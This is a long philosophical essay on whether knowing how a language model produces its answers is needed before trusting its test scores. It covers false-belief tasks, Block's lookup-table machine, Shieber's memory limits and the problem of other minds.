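# Must we know how a model produces its answers before trusting what its test scores show?

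## What is the disagreement about?

Psychologists and teachers use test scores as evidence of abilities that nobody can observe directly. When a child gets a page of sums right, the teacher concludes that the child can do arithmetic and expects the child to get other sums right. Researchers now give many of the same tests to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and the models often score well. Some researchers hold that a good score from a non-human system is no evidence of the underlying ability, or much weaker evidence than it would be for a person, until we know how the system produced its answers. Others reply that we credit people with abilities based on what they do, without examining their brains, and that we should judge machines by the same standard.

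The dispute has been especially sharp over theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. The task asks what a character with a mistaken belief will think or do. In one example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. The reader knows that the bag contains popcorn and is asked what Sam believes it contains. To answer "chocolate", the reader has to separate what is in the bag from what Sam has had a chance to learn.

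Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave eleven language models forty tasks of this kind. In half of them, as in Sam's story, a container holds something unexpected; in the other half, someone moves an object while the main character is away. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch, to keep models from passing by recalling them from their training data. Each task included a false-belief story, three control stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. Each of these eight stories had two questions, one about the facts and one about the belief, and a model had to answer all sixteen correctly to get credit for the task. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, with 90% of those about unexpected contents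 and 60% of those about moved objects. That is about the level of six-year-olds in a meta-analysis of 178 studies, and studies of children typically use more lenient scoring.

The control stories matter because a program that always assumed the character was mistaken would do very well on the false-belief stories but fail the controls. A shortcut like this may have inflated the scores in the first version of the study, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). One GPT-3 model that originally scored 90% fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%.

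In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) paraphrases a dilemma that Kosinski drew from his results. If false-belief tasks are a valid measure of theory of mind, we should concede that models which pass them have it. If the models do not have it, the tasks are not measuring it, and psychologists need to re-examine what they have been measuring in children. Ullman reads Kosinski as accepting that the models have theory of mind. Kosinski is more guarded in the revised study, where he argues that some of the models' success may come from tracking what the characters believe and leaves the verdict to the reader.

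Ullman first responded that GPT-3.5 had not really passed, because small changes to the stories, such as making Sam's bag transparent, led it to wrong answers. He also argued that even if a later model coped with every such change, we could still doubt it while accepting the test as valid for people. We judge minds partly by what is likely to be producing their answers. We can ignore a recording that tells us to have a nice day when a simple detector sets it off, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words to us. (Ullman cites the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that intelligence depends on how behaviour comes about as well as on the behaviour.) So a psychologist can go on using false-belief tasks with children and still doubt an LLM with the same score, because children hear orders of magnitude less language than an LLM takes in and their minds probably have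 a different structure.

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, are not convinced by this argument. One reason to treat machines differently from people is that a model trained on a particular test can learn its quirks, but the models in these studies had no such training. People are also sensitive to the statistics of language. If a story's wording reveals the answer, people may be relying on the wording too, and then psychologists do have to worry about the tests they use on children.

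The scores that prompted the dilemma came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, though simple changes to the format can still disrupt their performance. Ullman expected something like this, and compared assessing one model after another to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth have to fill a basin with holes in it. The dilemma remains, and it is now harder to avoid by saying that models fail the tests.

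### Capacity, performance and mechanism

A capacity is what a test is meant to measure, such as arithmetic or reasoning about beliefs. Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, also call it competence. Performance is how well a system does on a given test on a given occasion. A system can perform badly despite having the capacity, or perform well without it. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a child may fail a false-belief task because she does not understand how the question is worded. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a comparable case for LLMs, which take in text as chunks of several letters. A model may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", and if it then gets a question about the word's letters wrong, the trouble is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. Someone who has memorised the answer sheet, on the other hand, performs well but may lack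 the capacity. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, observe that sceptics about LLMs mostly use the distinction to discount successes, although in people we more commonly use it to excuse failures.

Definitions can prejudge this question. *Deflating Deflationism* describes competence as the internal representational and inferential capabilities that go with a task. Anyone who adopts that wording has already agreed that a capacity depends partly on how a system works internally, which someone who thinks of a capacity as a reliable tendency to get things right has not.

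The mechanism, or process, is the series of steps inside a system that turns the question into the answer. The level at which we describe these steps matters. One could in principle write out an LLM as a single mathematical function, but Millière and Buckner note that this would be useless for explaining how the model behaves in a specific context. In the popcorn case, we want something more like an algorithm. Does the model keep a record of what Sam has seen, separate from its record of what is in the bag, and use the right one when the question is about Sam? Or does it complete a familiar pattern of words?

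Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, uses "mechanism" differently. He argues that we already know the mechanism of LLMs, the statistical optimisation of token prediction (tokens are the chunks just described), and that it is enough to explain what they do without appealing to understanding. If he were right, there would be no unknown process to argue about. But "it predicts the next token" describes the task a network is trained to do, not the steps it takes to do so. A network that tracks Sam's beliefs and one that completes remembered phrases would both be predicting the next token, and the argument is about which of them we have. Vannacci grants that the models' complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output.

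### Same answers, same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to an ambiguity in the phrase "have theory of mind". Suppose a person observes an action *A* and, by some computation *f*, concludes that the agent is in mental state *M*. A model receives a description of the same action and arrives at *M′* by its own computation *f′*. Saying that the model has theory of mind can mean that it gives the answers people give (*M* = *M′*), which is called behaviour matching, or that it reaches them by the same computation (*f* = *f′*), which is called computation matching.

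Their simpler example is multiplication. Someone who asks whether an LLM has learned to multiply may want to know whether it gives the same products as people do, however it gets them, or whether it has learned the algorithm that people use. A lookup table, a stored list of questions with their answers, could meet the first standard but not the second. Hu and colleagues add that people sometimes use lookup tables too. Anyone who learned the times tables by heart does so for seven times eight. So people don't use a single process even in arithmetic, and psychologists disagree about which process they use in theory of mind. Some think we apply a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions and work backwards, others that we simulate the other person's decision with our own minds, and others that we judge mental states more directly from what we can see. A researcher who demands that *f*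 = *f′* is therefore comparing two computations that no one can yet write down.

Hu and colleagues also parody the dilemma with a robot. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks a child or an animal on the forehead with a red dot and provides a mirror. A subject that reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection has apparently recognised itself. An engineer hears about the test and programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in its sensory field. The robot passes, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognises its reflection or the mirror test does not test self-recognition in people. Neither has to be true, because we can say that the robot passed in an uninteresting way and still believe that children pass in an interesting one.

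This seems to refute the dilemma's logic, since a test can be good evidence in one population and worthless in another. It does less to show that LLMs are in the robot's position, and Hu and colleagues say only that something similar may be true of them. The engineer wrote the robot's rule with the test in mind, whereas nobody wrote a rule about popcorn bags into GPT-4. More importantly, we know the robot's program, just as we believe that the greeting in Ullman's example comes from a detector and a recording. In both cases, what we know about the process, or think we know, gives us a reason to set the behaviour aside. We mostly do not know what process an LLM uses, and it takes a separate argument to show that this ignorance should have the same effect as knowing that the process is the wrong one.

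The distinction explains some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues find that people who credit LLMs with theory of mind mostly point to answers that match humans', while people who deny it mostly use altered test items to argue that the models' computation differs from ours. Both groups could be correct. But they would still disagree if they agreed on terms, because the people who point to matching answers generally take them as evidence of a capacity.

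### Having a capacity and knowing that something has it

People tend to confuse two claims here. The process claim is that having a capacity consists partly in using the right kind of process, so a lookup table does not multiply, however many answers it gets right. The knowledge claim is that nobody is justified in attributing the capacity to a system until they know what process it uses. Even if we accept the process claim because of the robot, the knowledge claim does not follow from it.

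Gold is a helpful comparison. A metal is gold because of the number of protons in its atoms, but long before anyone had heard of protons, goldsmiths could justifiably tell gold from brass by its weight and its resistance to acid. Their external tests were good evidence of an internal fact they didn't know about.

Ullman imagines a machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. He says we should not average the results and call the machine more than 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned a general method. Suppose instead that the machine correctly answers 55,593 and goes on to get several thousand other products of three-digit numbers right, all drawn at random from the 810,000 possible pairs. If we also know that its memory is far too small to hold that many answers, we can be confident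 that it is working them out, by long multiplication or in some way we have not identified. This reasoning relies on one fact about the machine's internals, the size of its memory, but does not require knowing its algorithm.

The process claim does have a consequence for how we read scores. If a system cannot have the capacity without the right process, then, whatever the score,

$$P(\text{capacity} \mid \text{score}) \;\le\; P(\text{right process} \mid \text{score}).$$

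Suppose someone has seen the score and still thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is looking its answers up. They cannot be more than 50% confident that it has the capacity. So anyone who accepts the process claim and credits a model with a capacity is committed to a view about what is going on inside it. The inequality does not restrict where support for that view comes from, which might be an examination of the model's internals or more evidence of its behaviour.

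The knowledge claim needs a further premise, that for the system in question, behaviour could never distinguish the right process from the wrong ones well enough. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which sets out a framework for deciding when an AI system's output justifies crediting it with a human-like competence, starts from the related premise that systems with very different internal organisation can produce the same outputs. That is true, and it means that outputs never prove what the process was. But evidence can be strong without being proof, and how strong it is presumably depends on the test and the system.

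The knowledge claim does not depend on the process claim either. Someone might think that being able to multiply just means reliably giving the right products across the whole range of numbers, by any method. They could still want to know the algorithm a model uses, because a test samples only a tiny part of that range and we could use the algorithm to work out what answers the model would give for the rest.

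### Who holds what

The strong mechanism requirement applies the strongest form of the knowledge claim to machines. It holds that a non-human system's score gives no information about a capacity until we know the process that produced the score. It is hard to find anyone who states the requirement that strongly, but the philosopher Alex Grzankowski, who objects to judging models as black boxes, comes close. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) calls analysis of a model's mechanisms essential for judging whether the model implements the constructs that a cognitive theory proposes, though its framework also includes comparisons of behaviour. The requirement is most plausible for this kind of research, because a researcher who wants to use an LLM as a model of how people think is asking whether its computations match theirs, and matching answers alone cannot settle that.

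The weaker versions, which give the score some weight but less, are much more common. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* treats successful output as one part of a package of evidence. Jones and colleagues write that the case for theory of mind in an LLM has to include "probably mechanistic evidence" alongside empirical and theoretical support. Van Duijn and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence and put at the top experiments that alter what a model represents to see whether its answers change. Millière and Buckner argue that a false-belief task is valid for children because of plausible assumptions about how children solve it, and that someone has to show that similar assumptions hold for LLMs. Ullman thinks we should start with a strong presumption that a model does not have theory of mind, partly because people so readily see minds where there are none.

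A person can doubt what test scores show without asking to look inside the model. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) cite Morgan's Canon, a rule from the study of animal behaviour that researchers should prefer explanations in terms of simpler faculties where they can. They add that the rule may lack justification. They consider success on isolated tasks insufficient, but much of what they ask for is further and more varied testing, including theory-of-mind problems whose whole pattern differs from anything in the published literature.

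A separate position is that an LLM could not have the capacity at all, because it has no grounding in the world and no social interaction. Jones and colleagues associate this view with John Searle and with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Finding a neat belief-tracking algorithm inside a model need not change the mind of someone who holds this view, but it would give someone who holds a mechanism requirement the evidence they lacked.

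On the behavioural view, enough of the right behaviour justifies attributing a capacity to a system, whatever it is made of. Kosinski cites Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett in support. Turing remarked that instead of arguing over whether other people think, we follow the polite convention that everyone does. Kosinski holds that the distinction between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it is largely meaningless in practice. The most prominent recent statement of the view, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), concludes that AI does. With other people, Chen and colleagues write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). We judge people by what they do, how they talk and which problems they can solve, and Chen and colleagues want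 artificial systems judged the same way.

Chen and colleagues, who defend the behavioural view, say that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they set out tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, from adequate conversation through olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems to revolutionary scientific discoveries, and judge that frontier models have reached the second tier. A defender of the behavioural view can therefore agree with Ullman that a handful of popcorn stories shows rather little. They disagree about whether any amount of good behaviour could make up for not knowing how a model produces its answers, and about whether our confidence in other people rests on their behaviour alone or also on much that we already believe about how people work.

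## Can two systems behave alike when only one has the capacity?

Ned Block made the best-known argument that good behaviour can never guarantee a capacity, which Ullman cites. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that would reply sensibly to anything a person typed to it for an hour but would have no intelligence. By "intelligence" he means the ability to think or reason at all. If he is right, two systems can give equally sensible answers to every question they could be asked, even when only one of them has the capacity.

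### The machine that looks everything up

Block attacks a definition of intelligence that grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. On the crudest version of the definition, anything that passes is intelligent and anything that fails is not. Block improves the definition before criticising it. A machine might pass or fail by accident, so he replaces passing with a disposition to pass. Judges are also easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and giving stock replies, such as a question about fathers when someone mentioned their own. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes, for the sake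 of argument, that we can say independently what counts as a sensible reply. Finally, someone who is paralysed or playing dumb is still intelligent, so he requires only that a system be able to reply sensibly, whether or not it does.

Under the repaired definition, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Block then describes a machine that satisfies this definition.

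The number of strings of text that two people could type to each other in an hour is enormous but finite. Imagine a huge team of programmers who go through all of them and record on tape the ones in which the second party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on the tape that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. A more compact version stores a tree. The programmers write a single reply to each thing the judge might say, and below that reply the tree branches again for everything the judge might say next.

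The machine meets the definition, because it has a sensible reply to anything. But it only matches strings. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already sketched such a machine in 1956, as Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. They observed that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition without matching our usual idea of thinking.

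Block's argument for psychologism rules out one kind of process, but it does not require a machine's computation to match a person's. He imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent. He admits that he cannot say much about what the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

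John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is a similar story in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for manipulating the symbols. The answers are good, but the person does not understand them. Searle concludes that no computer could understand anything just by running a program, since computers too only manipulate symbols. His argument applies to every program, so learning which one a machine runs could not change his mind, whereas Block objects to one trivial program and thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. In an interview with Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replies that the person in the room could not answer "What's the time?" by manipulating symbols. They would have to look at a clock, which uses their own understanding,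 or rely on some other device, and then their ignorance of Chinese would no longer show that the whole system lacks understanding.

### Is it the processing that gives the machine away?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine has no intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour is what shows this, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. As he explains to Marshall, we know the machine is unintelligent because it can reproduce only the answers that people gave it in advance. If they had given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. On this view, the machine fools the judge because the judge does not know the limits of what it can do with language.

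Ben-Yami's argument is not very convincing. During the hour, the machine has a sensible answer to every possible series of questions, so nothing it says or would say shows that it lacks the capacity. Ben-Yami relies on the fact that the machine retrieves its answers instead of working them out, which is a coarse fact about its process. The machine would give a stupid answer only if someone changed the tape. One could object that it has no answers after the hour ends, which is a fact about its behaviour. Block replies that programmers could in principle write a table for a test of any given length, and that people cannot go on for ever either.

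Ben-Yami's position is closer to Block's than this dispute suggests. He holds that whatever settles whether someone thinks or wants something must be public, or at least able to be made public, but he does not limit it to behaviour. An engineer who opened the machine and found the tape could show it to everyone. Both philosophers would then agree about the machine, for much the same reason.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, doubts that the machine would have to be unintelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks where the table would come from. He imagines an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, which reads each remark, updates its beliefs and replies. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out copies of a repeated step instead of an instruction to repeat it. Because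 the test lasts only an hour, one could in principle unroll the model until only a gigantic tree of "if the judge says this, reply with that" remained, which is Block's table. The program's answers never change along the way, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent. He argues that if the model had beliefs, the table has them too.

But a property can disappear gradually, without any single step removing it. Ben-Yami makes this point to Marshall about the ancient paradox of the heap, noting that no single day turns a child into an adult but many days together do. The first program in McDermott's series works out what to say and the last only looks it up, and that difference could build up gradually. McDermott's argument does make the comparison with a toaster look hasty, since it is hard to have reliable intuitions about an object that contains the results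 of every thought Aunt Bertha might have in an hour. Still, most people who have written about the machine accept Block's logical point, including his most determined critic, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber.

### How large the table would be

Block knew that nobody could build his machine. He estimates that an hour's test would involve about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that this does not matter because he is attacking a definition. If being intelligent *means* being able to reply sensibly, then nothing unintelligent could have that ability, even in imagination, so one imaginary example is enough to refute the definition.

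In McDermott's more detailed version of the table, each reply needs a record of its timing as well as its words, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if a machine did not. He limits the judge to messages of 500 characters, built mostly from the 10,000 most common English words. Even so, the judge could say about 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> things in a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubes with sides of one Planck length (about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres), the smallest volume physicists usually consider. For an interview of roughly fifty exchanges, McDermott estimates in his draft that the tree has about 10<sup>17,500</sup> points. He raises this to 10<sup>22,278</sup> in the version published in 2014, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

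Shieber turns the question round and asks how long a test the largest possible table could pass. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, starts with the rate at which conversation produces new possibilities. English is fairly predictable, and he assumes that each character carries only about one bit of information, the equivalent of one yes-or-no choice. With five characters to a word and 200 words a minute, that gives

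$$\frac{5 \times 200}{60} \approx 16.7 \text{ bits per second.}$$

So there are about $2^{16.7t}$ ways for $t$ seconds of talk to go. Every additional second multiplies the number by roughly 100,000.

The table needs at least one bit of storage for each of these possibilities. Shieber is as generous as he can be about storage. He allows one bit in every Planck-length cube, which is far denser than any real device, and lets the table fill a sphere as wide as the distance light travels in 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe. That comes to about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits. The table is therefore large enough only if

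$$2^{16.7t} \le 5 \times 10^{183}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \le \frac{\log_2(5 \times 10^{183})}{16.7} \approx 36.6 \text{ seconds.}$$

The result hardly depends on the details, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the storage. If the universe were ten times as old, Shieber's sphere would be ten times as wide, but the limit would rise only to 37.2 seconds. Because space has expanded, the region we can observe is several times wider than the sphere, but not ten times wider. The calculation treats every word as a choice that multiplies the possibilities, whereas a tree needs only one reply to each remark. If the machine did half the talking, the limit would roughly double, to a little over a minute.

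A table the size of the universe would also be useless in a conversation, because a signal would take billions of years to bring back a reply from the far side. When Shieber requires that signals be able to cross the store during the test, the limit on the conversation's length falls to about 27 seconds, and he no longer has to assume anything about the size of the universe. For a machine with a one-mile radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words.

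### A test as an interactive proof

The size of the table matters only if passing the test shows that the machine would need all of it. A machine that had good answers only to the questions it happened to get could have stored them in very little space. So we have to infer from the conversations a judge had how the machine would have done in the ones the judge might have had. Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science to make this inference.

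Suppose Victoria has two large networks of dots joined by lines. Peter tells her that they are different networks, not one network drawn in two ways. Checking this herself would take far too long, so she secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its dots and asks Peter which one she started with. If the networks differ, and Peter can do the computation, he will always know. If they are the same, the shuffled copy fits both and he can only guess, so he will be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly $k$ times in a row is 1 in $2^k$, or about one in a million after twenty rounds. Victoria can make the probability of a mistake as small as she likes by adding rounds, though she never gets a logical proof.

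A Turing test can work in a similar way. Let us say that a machine has a general ability to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge tries $k$ of them, chosen at random, and the machine does well in three quarters. It may have been lucky, as someone may be who throws darts at random and mostly hits a small red patch. But Shieber shows that if the machine lacks the general ability, the probability of such a good result is less than

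$$e^{-k/16}.$$

This is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for a thousand. A machine that could handle half of all possible conversations by looking them up would need half of the full table, and halving the table adds only 0.06 seconds to the time limit.

If a machine keeps passing tests that are longer than the limit, we can be practically certain, without looking inside it, that it is not a lookup table. Shieber accepts that Block is right "in principle", and his own criterion of intelligence even includes a condition on the machine's internals, that it must not rely on a memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But unlike Block, he thinks a test of behaviour can tell us whether a machine meets that condition. Block's machine therefore supports the process claim, that having a capacity depends partly on the process that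 produces the answers, but not the knowledge claim, that we must identify that process before trusting the test scores.

The reasoning depends on how the judge chooses the questions. No human judge chooses at random from all possible conversations, so the exact probabilities do not carry over to real tests, and Shieber offers interactive proofs as an analogy rather than a formal model. More importantly, the programmers must not be able to predict the questions. If the judge keeps to subjects they have prepared for, the transcript will look just as impressive but will not be evidence of the machine's general ability. Shieber compares this to a rigged product demonstration.

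The answers must also come from the machine itself. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other. Block similarly describes a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Shieber's program is tiny, so no limit on storage would rule it out. A judge has to know at least that nobody outside the machine is supplying the replies.

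### Programs that are smaller than the table

Block's argument shows that good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it does not show that good behaviour is weak evidence of intelligence. As Shieber notes, a monkey hitting keys at random could also type an hour of sensible conversation, yet nobody considers conversation weaker evidence because of this. The evidence would be weak only if systems that behave well without having the capacity were reasonably common among those we might actually be testing. Block needed to show only that one such system is conceivable, and he claimed no more than that for his main argument.

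Language models are too small to be Block's lookup table. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. By Shieber's reasoning, a table of that size could cover only 2.6 seconds of conversation, or about nine words. A model that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something else.

A machine that passes the test without storing every possible conversation still need not be thinking. Shieber's limit applies only to a machine that stores each conversation separately, and a program can cover many conversations with a single rule. ELIZA could respond to anything with two hundred lines of code. Its answers were often poor, and a judge trying to expose it could usually do so quickly, but not by calculating how much memory it needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious gap in the argument from size, because even if a lookup table is physically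 impossible, other ways of merely simulating intelligence may be possible. Block suggests a hybrid machine, with a relatively small number of trees and a set of tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well in the test as most people.

McDermott objects that using tricks to shrink the table changes the argument. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." The full table needs a separate tree for every name the judge might have given. A programmer could save a lot of space by storing the name in a labelled slot and using one tree for all of them. But the program would then be keeping track of information from the conversation and using it later, which is a small part of what we hoped an intelligent program would do. Shrinking the table by thousands of orders of magnitude would take many more such devices, for syntax, changes of subject and knowledge of the world. McDermott thinks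 that anyone who managed this would have solved the main problems of artificial intelligence, and that people who believe a bag of simple tricks would be enough should have to produce one.

A program for long multiplication can replace a table of every product of two three-digit numbers with a few lines of code, and it is still doing multiplication. A program that got the last digit right and estimated the rest would also be short, and it would pass a test that checked only last digits. Both programs are far too small to contain the table, but we can tell them apart by checking the whole product.

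Full-length conversation on any subject is a very demanding test, because a trick that works for one kind of question will usually fail on another. Block describes a robot that would pass without a table, by working out what you would say from a complete description of your psychological mechanisms, and he suggests that it might not be thinking. This example is much less persuasive than the table, since the robot would be going through something like your own reasoning. Block told Shieber in 2002 that the claim went too far.

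Most tests of language models are much narrower than a conversation. Kosinski's forty false-belief tasks contain 640 questions, and all the stories and answers would fit in a small book. A lookup table could easily pass that test if its makers had seen the questions. Newly written stories like his prevent this, but a model may still be able to answer stories of a familiar kind with a simple rule, like those his control stories detect. Shieber's limit doesn't rule out such a shortcut, because it takes up almost no space. Whether the shortcut can produce a high score depends on what else the test asks.

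We do not usually worry about this with people. Block considers whether he might be a lookup machine himself and finds the idea hard to take seriously. He says that common sense and every issue of every journal of cognitive psychology count against it. He already has a good deal of evidence about how people work before he hears a particular person speak.

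## Why do we trust test scores from people?

We usually know our own thoughts and feelings without inferring them, but we have to infer other people's from what they say and do. Philosophers call the question of what justifies these inferences the problem of other minds. They have mostly asked how we know that other people have minds at all, which is a much bigger question than whether a pupil can add fractions. But their answers also bear on test scores, because each gives a reason to treat another person's behaviour as a sign of something we cannot see.

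### Analogy and best explanation

One traditional answer is an argument by analogy from one's own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes John Stuart Mill, who gave two reasons for believing that other people had thoughts and feelings. They had bodies like his, and he knew that having such a body was a precondition of his own feelings. They also behaved in the ways that his own feelings caused him to behave. A common objection is that Mill was generalising from a single example. Alec Hyslop thinks the argument can survive this if it relies on the bodies more than on the behaviour. Similar causes have similar effects, so if certain states of Mill's body caused his pains, similar states of his neighbour's body should have caused pains in the neighbour. Behaviour is weaker evidence because similar effects can have different causes, and the neighbour might wince without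 being in pain. This version of the argument depends almost entirely on shared make-up, so it is no help with a machine that has no body like ours.

The other standard answer is an inference to the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons explain what we can see better than anything else. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we believe in other people's minds for the same reason. He considered rival explanations, such as that God controls other people like puppets or that only one person's behaviour has mental causes, and found them implausible.

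As stated, this argument does not require other minds to work like ours. Its supporters count that as an advantage, because they can also use it to defend belief in the minds of animals that think and behave quite differently from us. But we still rely on shared make-up when we reject the rival explanations as implausible. It would be odd for only one person's behaviour to have mental causes, mainly because other people are born, grow up and apparently function in the same way. Andrew Melnyk makes the related point that behaviour is not enough evidence unless we combine it with what we know from our own case. The rival explanations are also less far-fetched for machines. A stored list of answers would explain a computer's score on a short quiz quite well, whereas a God who controls people like puppets is a poor explanation of a neighbour's conversation.

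In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) explains when it makes sense to reason from one's own case to other people's. Someone with a navel can sensibly conclude that other people have navels, but someone with a purple bow tie would be silly to conclude that other people have purple bow ties. The inference depends on whether the cases share a source, not on how many examples we have. If someone filled two urns with coloured balls from the same supply, even one ball drawn from the first may tell us something about the second, whereas a thousand would tell us nothing if the urns were filled independently.

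So we need a reason to think that the two cases go together, and for people and animals Sober finds one in common ancestry. Suppose that two related individuals, Self and Other, behave in the same way. Self does so because of a mental state *M*, but some other mechanism *A* could also have produced the behaviour. If their distant ancestors did not behave like this, *M* need only have evolved once for both of them to have it. If Self has *M* and Other has *A*, there must have been at least two separate changes. Under modest assumptions about inheritance,

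$$P(\text{Self has } M \mid \text{Other has } M) \;>\; P(\text{Self has } M \mid \text{Other has } A),$$

which means that finding *M* in Self is evidence that Other has it too.

We cannot tell from the inequality how strong the evidence is. The argument from ancestry also works only if Self and Other inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor rather than evolving it separately. The support disappears if we discover that they use different neural machinery, because then at least two changes must have occurred whether or not they share the mental state.

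Computers share no ancestors with us. People design them to behave in certain ways, but Sober doubts that this gives us a reason to expect mechanisms like ours behind the behaviour. He leaves open the possibility of crediting a computer with mental states, but concludes that we would have to judge it by its behaviour, without drawing on our own case as evidence. LLMs are a slightly harder case because they learn from text that people wrote, and Sober points out that teaching, like ancestry, can make two individuals alike. But training rewards a model for predicting people's words, which explains why its writing resembles ours without showing how similar its internal mechanisms are.

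### Children, crows and language models

Grzankowski (2024) uses the same kind of reasoning to criticise tests of LLMs in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. He is responding to Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who gave GPT-4 tasks based on psychological research and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski thinks they assumed that a test good enough for children must be good enough for LLMs.

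Grzankowski asks why, when a child passes a false-belief task, we don't suspect her of mere mimicry or of running through a fixed routine, as some insects do. We are confident that a cognitive process in the brain is responsible when an adult easily passes the same kind of test, and we infer that the same kind of process best explains the child's success. Grzankowski says two bodies of evidence justify this inference. Evolutionary biology gives us reason to think that much of what is true of adult brains is also true of children's, and surgeons and brain imagers have directly observed important similarities. This background knowledge lets us dismiss the idea that children are just sophisticated mimics.

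Crows are a middle case. A crow may bend a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. We can vary the task to check that the crow is not repeating a routine by rote, but Grzankowski points out that even a flexible performance could come from a complicated, unintelligent process unlike anything in people. He thinks we reject this possibility for much the same reasons as with the child. We have evolutionary grounds to expect relevant similarities between crow brains and human brains, and researchers who examine and manipulate crow brains have found some.

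Grzankowski argues that we do not have enough of this support when we test an LLM. Like Ullman, he points out that a model takes in far more language than any person, and he adds that it runs on silicon. He does not think that intelligence has to be biological or humanlike, so he allows that GPT-4 might have an alien intelligence. But we would need tests for alien intelligence, or for intelligence of any kind, to establish that, and we cannot assume that the tests we use on children are suitable. He also notes that the chess computer Deep Blue performed impressively without intelligence, and that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to people's unintended cues. Grzankowski does think that LLMs show real sparks of intelligence, but he bases this on research into their internals.

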